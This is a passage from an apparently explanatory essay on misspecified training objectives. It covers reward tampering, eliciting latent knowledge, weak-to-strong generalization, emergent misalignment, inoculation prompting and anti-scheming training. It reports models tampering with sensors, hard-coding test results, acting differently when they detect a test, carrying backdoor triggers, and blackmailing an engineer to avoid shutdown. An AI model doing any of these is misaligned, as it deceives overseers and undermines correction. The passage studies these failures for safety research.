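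The agent could ignore episodes where the reward isn't visible. If the reward were visible in a random 5% of episodes, the agent would need about twenty times as many episodes to get the same amount of feedback, but the feedback would still concern the right objective. To learn faster, it can use the episodes with visible rewards to find signals that are easier to obtain and predict the true reward, such as the user's answer to "is the room clean?" or the absence of visible dirt. It also has to learn when these signals are unreliable. For example, a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug leaves no visible dirt, but a thorough inspection would find the mess.

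Suppose the robot hides a mess under the rug in 2% of its early episodes. If somebody inspects 50 episodes at random, there is a 36% chance that none of them includes a hidden mess, and visible dirt then looks like a perfect signal. If training on that signal makes hiding more common, say in 20% of episodes, the chance that another 50 inspections all miss it is about 1 in 70,000. Occasional inspections can correct the error because the inspector lifts the rug and sees what a camera pointed at the floor would miss.

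Amodei and colleagues also describe a video game version, in which an agent could learn to play from very few direct rewards by reading the score on the screen. But the agent might also be able to change the displayed score without changing the real one.

### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when people can see only camera footage of the outcome. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. A model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows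 it on its pedestal.

To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, where "knowledge" only has to mean information inside the network that affects its predictions. They consider adding a second output to the network, the reporter, and training it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers for simple situations, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

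Two rules fit the simple situations. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
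| A thief takes it after clumsy tampering | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable training examples, and the two rules have the same loss on them. If people make a mistake anywhere in the training data, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues favour installing more cameras, which helps people notice more kinds of tampering. But the human simulator then uses the extra footage too, so the rules still agree wherever people get the answer right.

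Christiano and colleagues illustrate the two rules with a simplified model of how the predictor and the person reason. The predictor might have a separate variable for the contents of each position in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator checks every position until it finds the diamond, then reports the matching value. The human simulator ignores the predictor's other variables and reruns the person's reasoning on the predicted footage. Real networks are more complicated, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a sound training method should at least work in this simple case.

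"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so its example doesn't show that failure is likely. It even says that, at first sight, training could plausibly produce the direct translator, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs.

### The 2026 impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how variables affect one another. The variables include the agent's decision $D$, here its answer to a question, and its reward $U$. Arrows into $D$ show what the agent can observe, and arrows into $U$ show what the reward can depend on.

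For example, an agent answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three, but nobody measures it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. This makes sunshine latent for the developers. When circumstances change, such as when the reports come from a hotter country, the probabilities of some variables change too. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it maximises its expected reward under every set of probabilities considered.

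They represent the agent's beliefs as its own model of the world, without claiming that it has a mind. If the agent observes $o$, its answer $y$ about a variable $Y$ is honest when

$$\Pr_A(Y=y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad\text{for every } \hat{y},$$

where $\Pr_A$ is the probability in the agent's model. The answer is truthful if $Y$ really equals $y$. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally be honest and wrong. For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to train for honesty.

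Their lemma shows how this can fail. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose that in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ performs very badly on $U$. If training may produce any robustly capable agent, it may then produce one that performs very badly on $U$ in that situation, which is a case of goal misgeneralization. This follows because an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ everywhere is also optimal for $U$ in the training situations, so training does not rule it out.

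In the main theorem, $U$ rewards the true answer and $\tilde{U}$ rewards whatever answer the evaluator believes. If the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside training, the two objectives satisfy the conditions of the lemma. Training may therefore produce an "evaluation simulator", a generalisation of the human simulator, even though all the feedback was correct.

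By a companion theorem, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who marks a random 10% of programs wrongly makes no learnable mistakes, because the best guess about the verdict is still the truth. But if the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, the best guess about the verdict on programs with that bug is "correct", and an agent that maximises its reward will give that answer.

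The main result is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because it states only that no such training produces an honest agent *with certainty*. It gives no probability that training fails. It also depends heavily on the assumption that the training is indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. In the collage experiment, four cues fitted the labels equally well, but training was far from indifferent and reliably produced models that used the handwritten digit. If training produced honest agents just as reliably, the theorem would not apply, although developers would need evidence of this beyond the questions they can check.

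The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so feedback from inside the model may offer another way around it. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but calculate them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which try to read a network's internal calculations. Better instruments can also make a latent variable observable. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

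Their other assumptions mostly make honesty easier to achieve. The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of those variables, and the agent never misperceives its observations. The companion theorem needs further technical conditions, including that the agent's answer doesn't influence anything else that affects its reward.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

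Neither argument indicates how often a model trained on fallible answers would copy its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this by using a small language model as the teacher:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels.
2. The small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
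4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best result it could reach.

The share of the performance gap that the student recovers is

$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that copied all the teacher's answers would close none of it. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

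| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
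| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Further training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

The students almost always did better than their teachers, which is surprising because they were trained only to reproduce the teachers' labels. Results were worst on the last task, which is the closest to how developers train chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

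The students copied some of their teachers' errors. They often agreed with their teachers on a larger share of questions than the teachers got right. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. Some of those questions may be difficult for any model, so how accuracy changed during training is better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the true answers often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. For the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

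Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to memorise them. The kind of error also seems to matter, since in early experiments with artificial mistakes, students improved on the teacher more when its mistakes were harder to imitate.

The confidence method adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. When teacher and student were close in size, it helped little or did harm. The method resembles training on pseudo-labels and depends on a similar condition, which is that the student is usually right where it confidently disagrees with the teacher.

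### Results from 2025 and 2026

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also warns against training for too long on the teacher's labels, which fits the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students of weak teachers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and wrong labels given with high confidence can do severe damage when the inputs change.

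*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no teacher. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On mathematics problems and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this did as well as training on correct labels. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average scores were comparable to those of an assistant trained on human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

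But labels can be consistent and predictable without being about the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several such methods on data in which a feature other than truth was more prominent to the model. Some of the data were public statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. In other tests, nearly all the training examples had the same label, or some of the questions had no definite answer. No method did reliably well on any of these problems, and combining methods helped only partly. Most of the tests used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest current models would do.

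Canavan and colleagues also included easy-to-hard methods, which train on simple questions with correct labels in the hope that the training carries over to difficult ones, as in the vault example. The broader evidence that it does is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which training on easy data did almost as well on difficult questions as training on difficult data, and others in which difficult data worked better.

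The highest reported recovery is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak one's labels, with the task of predicting which chat answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97% of the gap in five days, compared with 23% for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. The weak and strong models were both small, with half a billion and four billion parameters.

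One of the agents' two best ideas also worked on mathematics and code, while the other failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts that needed neither the weak labels nor the strong model's abilities, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct.

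The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels. They could use the scores to choose between methods that fitted the weak labels equally well. Nobody could calculate such a score for questions that people can't answer. The 97% result therefore shows that good methods exist for this task, but not how to recognise one when the answers are unknown.

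### What pretraining makes easier

Burns and colleagues see reason for optimism because a model that can write complicated code has probably already learned to distinguish code that does what the user asked from code that doesn't. The labels then only have to select a concept that the model already has. One of their measurements supports this, because it showed that fine-tuning large models on a weak teacher's labels made the right answers easier to find inside them. Before any fine-tuning, a simple linear classifier fitted to the models' internal activity, using correct labels, was right on 72% of the questions in several language tasks. After fine-tuning on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier was right on 78%. Fine-tuning entirely on correct labels reached 82%.

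As in the ten-feature task, a few examples can be enough to select one item from a list. Even if pretraining has given a model a million unrelated yes/no concepts, 30 correct labels will almost certainly rule out all but the intended one. But the concept "what the person labelling would say" is related to the intended one, and it matches every label that person gives, whether there are 30 or 30 million. If the person gets even one label wrong, this concept fits the labels better than the intended one does.

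The optimistic reading therefore holds only if training favours the truth over imitating the labeller. The larger students were less prone to copying, which suggests that it does, but Burns and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. Pretraining hadn't taught those students to imitate small models, whereas it does expose language models to an enormous amount of human writing, so they are likely to be very good at predicting what people would say. The success on TruthfulQA is more encouraging because human writing contains many popular mistakes, though it also contains many corrections of them. Burns and colleagues note that many answers to their own language questions may also have appeared in some form in the pretraining text. An experiment with images suggests that such exposure isn't always necessary. Models pretrained without labels learned from labels supplied by AlexNet,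 an old image classifier, and did significantly better than AlexNet.

The evidence for the optimistic reading is strongest on questions that some people can already answer, and those are the only questions on which anyone can score a model. Burns and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. A model trained on human writing could probably predict a child's answers well, and adults could check whether it gave the child's answers or the right ones.

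## Language models trained with and without an explicit description

Most of the models described so far learned from labels or rewards alone. Unlike an image classifier, a language model can read a sentence such as "classify the animal and ignore the background", because its input is text. A designer can put a general statement like this beside the training examples or train the model on the statement itself. Researchers can therefore keep the answers in a training set the same, change only the words around them, and test whether the model learns a different rule.

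### The same insecure code, with and without a stated purpose

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary Python code and the answer contained a security flaw without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were about 6% of its answers to a larger set of questions fixed in advance. The researchers call such broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data "emergent misalignment".

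They also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control had the same answers as the original data, the insecure code can't have caused the misalignment by itself.

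The difference makes sense if we compare some of the rules that fit each dataset.

| Rule | Fits insecure code nobody asked for | Fits insecure code requested for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Put flaws in code and otherwise behave as before | Yes | Yes |
| Harm users without telling them | Yes | No |
| Do what the user asks | No | Yes |

GPT-4o already mostly followed the last rule, so training on the classroom data had little to change. The original data contradicted that rule but fit the other two equally well, because no example showed whether the harm should be limited to code.

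The effect has replicated fairly well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its benchmarks, with the largest increase (23.1 percentage points) on deception. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in four model families, with models of up to 397 billion parameters. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a study that did not find the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

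In GPT-4.1, the stated classroom purpose partly confined the misalignment to a particular context instead of preventing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained the model on the same classroom data, and its answers to the standard questions were almost never misaligned. When the researchers added a sentence about preparing materials for a class and a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. With the same additions, the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and was 0.3% for GPT-4o trained on the classroom data.

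Adding examples of good behaviour has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But the rate was 25.0% when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3% even when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

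These results fit the step-by-step argument at the start. The ordinary conversations rule out the rule "harm users everywhere" but not "harm users when the request looks like a coding task", which the standard questions can't detect.

### Ninety answers that fit one person

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) showed that harmless training answers can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. A model trained to give outdated names for bird species sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention.

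Another of their datasets had 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Each answer is harmless and true of many people, so someone checking the examples one at a time would find nothing to correct. All 90 questions asked for replies in an unusual format, and the researchers added 3,000 ordinary examples without that format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and asked for its name in the unusual format, 31% of the replies were "Hitler". In the same format, 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned, but the model behaved normally without the format.

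A model could store the 90 answers as separate facts, and would have to if its pretraining text contained no history. If that text included a lot about Hitler, the model can summarise all 90 answers with his name. As the theory section explained, a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and here the model acquired that language in pretraining.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

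If a stated purpose can stop a model from generalising too broadly, a designer might add one deliberately, as in inoculation prompting. The designer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait that the training examples contain, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. They repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and nothing else changed. Tested without that sentence, the new model almost always replied in English, but still often in capitals. A model trained with "You always capitalize your responses" instead still replied in Spanish, but no longer in capitals.

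The method also works when the two traits are in different examples. After training on an equal mix of Spanish and French answers, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included the sentence about Spanish, the model reliably replied in French.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained this way on three datasets gave far fewer misaligned answers afterwards and still learned the narrow task in each. One of the datasets contained nothing harmful, only unusual tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A description could also weaken a backdoor whose trigger the designer didn't know, by saying that the assistant is evil only when the user's message contains an unusual token. Labelled examples could not easily do this, because the designer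 would first have to find the trigger.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), a separate group, developed the method at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they tried it on four tasks, one of which closely resembles the example of cows on grass. For that task, they trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using only data in which all reviews that mentioned ambiance had high scores and all others had low ones. The correlation was reversed in the test data, so a model that relied on it did badly. Adding an instruction, only in training, to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. An instruction about food or shoe size worked much worse.

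In another of their tasks, every training answer was code that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, a model trained on these answers wrote correct programs more often than before training. It could still learn syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad answers.

The designer still has to know about the shortcut to describe it, just as they would to build a stress test for it. But describing the shortcut takes much less work than collecting reviews in which ambiance and scores don't match.

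### How the added sentence might work

A prompt's protection against emergent misalignment depends on its meaning. When Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error was protective, but a similar placebo that never mentioned errors was not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found more protection from prompts that ask for the trait than from placebos. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

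Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. To illustrate, suppose the chance of a Spanish answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where the score $s$ starts at −4.6, which gives 1%, and training stops once $s$ reaches 5. Training can raise $s$ through a general weight, which is always active, and through a second weight, which is active only when the training prompt is present. Gradient descent changes both weights equally when both are active, as with the radar and lidar.

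| Prompt during training | Score with that prompt at the start | Rise needed | Part of the rise that is general | Spanish answers afterwards, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 99% |
| An irrelevant sentence | −4.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 55% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6% |

The last row shows the mechanism Tan and colleagues propose. An untrained model already follows the instruction, so it has little to learn. Learning slows for the same reason as in gradient starvation, except that here the designer adds the easy cue on purpose and removes it later.

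The middle row shows the main criticism of the method. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven experimental set-ups and found that a fixed, arbitrary prompt in training can also keep a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They call this conditionalization, because the model learns to show the trait only when the prompt is present. Part of what looks like inoculation is therefore a side effect of changing the prompt between training and testing. They could not determine how large that part is, and it seems to depend strongly on the set-up.

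Conditionalization also weakens traits the designer wants. The sentence "You always speak in Spanish" is irrelevant to writing in capital letters, so the calculation predicts that the model will learn capitals less well too. Tan and colleagues saw this in GPT-4.1, but not in a smaller Qwen model. Varying the wording of the prompt during training sometimes restores the wanted trait, but according to Riché and Warncke it often makes the unwanted trait much harder to suppress.

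Placebos and irrelevant instructions are the right controls for conditionalization. In experiments that included them, they usually did much worse than the real instructions, so conditionalization was part of the effect there but probably not most of it.

The proposed mechanism doesn't explain every result either. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it inoculated. The two were correlated in four cases (0.57 to 0.90), as the mechanism predicts. In a fifth case, which used a base model (one not trained to follow instructions), none of the prompts brought out any cheating before training, yet they still worked far better than unrelated instructions. Training may link cheating more easily to a sentence about cheating, even if that sentence has no effect at the start.

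Small changes in wording can also matter for no obvious reason. On a task where a model learned to agree with users' solutions, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" inoculated well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

### What remains after the prompt is gone

Inoculation makes a trait appear less often by default but does not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation), the model seemed aligned. But it gave misaligned answers under several innocent system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

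A prompt with the opposite meaning can also bring a trait back. On the Hitler data, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models that had no inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates. When the inoculation prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, far fewer prompts triggered the trait, so the outcome depends on the wording here too.

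*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a specially created marker word. Negated versions of the prompt often still brought out misaligned behaviour. These models respond to the sentence partly as a cue rather than as a statement that can be true or false. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a trait put the model in an internal state like the one it had during inoculated training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted revival less well.

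Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) describe one partial remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. Inoculating every example never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait, so they took the 5% of examples that were free of it, repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the trait. Across six set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared much less under unrelated prompts than with plain inoculation, and more of the wanted trait survived. Mistaking a bad example for a clean one did much more damage than inoculating a clean one, so doubtful examples should get the inoculation prompt.

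Even then, users can type the inoculation prompt themselves. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on harmful advice about sports, money and medicine. When the models were trained with the improved method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, typing the English label made 12% to 32% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Africa and Holmes replaced the label with a new token that has no typed form, trained it to stand for the trait, and removed it before use. The rate was then at most 8%, and on one sports task it fell from 32% to 0.1%.

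Their method also hides the trait rather than deleting it. Putting the token back restores the behaviour, and an attacker with access to the weights could probably recover it too. The method failed on sycophancy (agreeing with users' false claims) and on harassment. A rival method that removes the parameters containing the trait leaked less in most tests, but on one model's sports task it kept the wanted trait in only 13% of answers, compared with 89% for their method.

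Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model generates its own answers, whereas in fine-tuning on fixed answers the prompt cannot change them. A prompt that permits cheating can therefore lead to more cheating, which then earns reward. The evidence is mixed. According to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation in Anthropic's production training reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated almost every time under the training prompt and hardly ever without it. According to Africa and Holmes, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

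Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. A model can keep cheating at code without becoming hostile in conversation, and preventing the hostility is useful even if the cheating continues. Anthropic apparently agrees, since its risk reports, as cited by Africa and Holmes, describe using inoculation in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

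An inoculation prompt excludes an unwanted rule, but the designer still needs information that identifies the intended one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* notes that a model given a false claim has to reject it and give the right answer. On a rebuilt set of arithmetic problems, inoculated models rarely did both.

### Training a model to use written rules

Inoculation describes what the designer doesn't want. OpenAI had already trained a model directly on the text of the rules it should follow. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) called this deliberative alignment, and OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

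1. A model receives a user's request together with the relevant part of a written safety policy. It writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the program discards the poor ones.
3. The program removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model thus has to learn the policy's content well enough to bring it up unprompted.
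4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it.

In many earlier methods, people or models used written guidelines only to choose labels, and the trained model had to infer the rules from those labels. Guan and colleagues reported that the new method made models more resistant to harmful requests while also reducing unnecessary refusals. Improving one usually worsens the other, because a model that has learned a crude rule such as "refuse anything that mentions weapons" will refuse some harmless requests and still answer some harmful ones. The safety training also carried over to other languages and to encoded requests, although it had included neither. However, comparing o1 with the older GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of the written policy, because o1 was also better at reasoning in general.

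In a follow-up, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, applied the method to covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, in tests that covered many situations unlike those in training. But after training, the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the frequency of these remarks, and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a rule like "behave well when this looks like a test", which fits good test results just as well as the intended rule does.

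### Examples of good conduct, and examples that give reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between examples and explanations. It addresses a failure that the company had found in its own Claude models and in those of other developers. In fictional scenarios, models sometimes pursued a strong goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

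They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios much like the test, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. Before training, they removed the instruction and again discarded any transcript with bad conduct. The assistant in these transcripts more often reasoned about its ethical obligations. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

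As in the classroom experiment, both sets show the same action with different words around it. A transcript in which the assistant carries on with its work fits "don't blackmail people to reach a goal", but it also fits "finish the urgent task first" or "ignore emails about staff". Stating the reason for the action rules out some of those alternatives.

The comparison doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference, though. The extra instruction may also have made the responses more careful, more detailed or more consistent. Kutasov and colleagues describe the change as an improvement in response quality. To isolate the effect of the explanations, they would need to compare responses of equal quality with and without them.

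### Advice, rewriting and the constitution

In the most efficient dataset, users describe an ethical dilemma they face, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant advises them. The dataset contained no agents. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, Kutasov and colleagues matched the result they had obtained with 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

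That matters more than the score on the three tests, because training on scenarios like those in the tests can lower the measured rate of misbehavior without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Advice to a user about copyright or a power grid is so unlike the test scenarios that a rule specific to those scenarios could not explain the improvement.

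To make the advice dataset, Claude drafted a dilemma from a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and then revised the draft. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution when answering the dilemma, and then rewrote its answer with the relevant section in view. Kutasov and colleagues left out individual steps to find out which mattered. When they left out revising the dilemmas, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. When they left out rewriting the answers, it was 19%, not far below the original 22%. They call this a 19-fold difference from the full method, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full method, although their introduction gives zero.

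This is strong evidence that the quality of the answers matters, but weaker evidence that including reasons does. The original answers gave advice about ethical dilemmas and were written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained reasons too. Either the reasons have to be good to help, or the rewriting helped by improving something else.

During training, Kutasov and colleagues also put an instruction to be ruthless in front of very well-behaved responses, and found that this reduced misalignment more than training without the instruction did. This suggests a link with inoculation, whose proposed mechanism predicts the same result. If an instruction that asks for bad conduct makes bad answers less surprising, it should make good answers more surprising, so training on good answers has to change the model more.

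Their other approach was to train on descriptions directly. Before any chat training, they fine-tuned a model on documents Claude had written about its constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that follow it. Training on a large, carefully built collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the rate kept falling as they added documents, up to 350 million tokens.

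Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, and learns from chats mainly how to use those facts. Models that remembered more of the constitution also chose blackmail less often, which is some evidence that they hadn't merely memorised it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, so it had not fully applied the description to its own behaviour.

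The fall from 65% to 19% is not due to description alone either. The stories narrate a character's choices as well as the reasons for them, so a story about an AI system behaving well is also an example of good behavior. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that combining principles with demonstrations of good conduct works best, which fits their data better than treating the two as alternatives.

Anthropic developed these methods, built the tests and trained the models, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that other laboratories might get different results. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents failed to protect a model from emergent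 misalignment caused by reward hacking, so rewards that contradict a description may override what a model learned from it earlier.

### Descriptions depend on concepts the model already has

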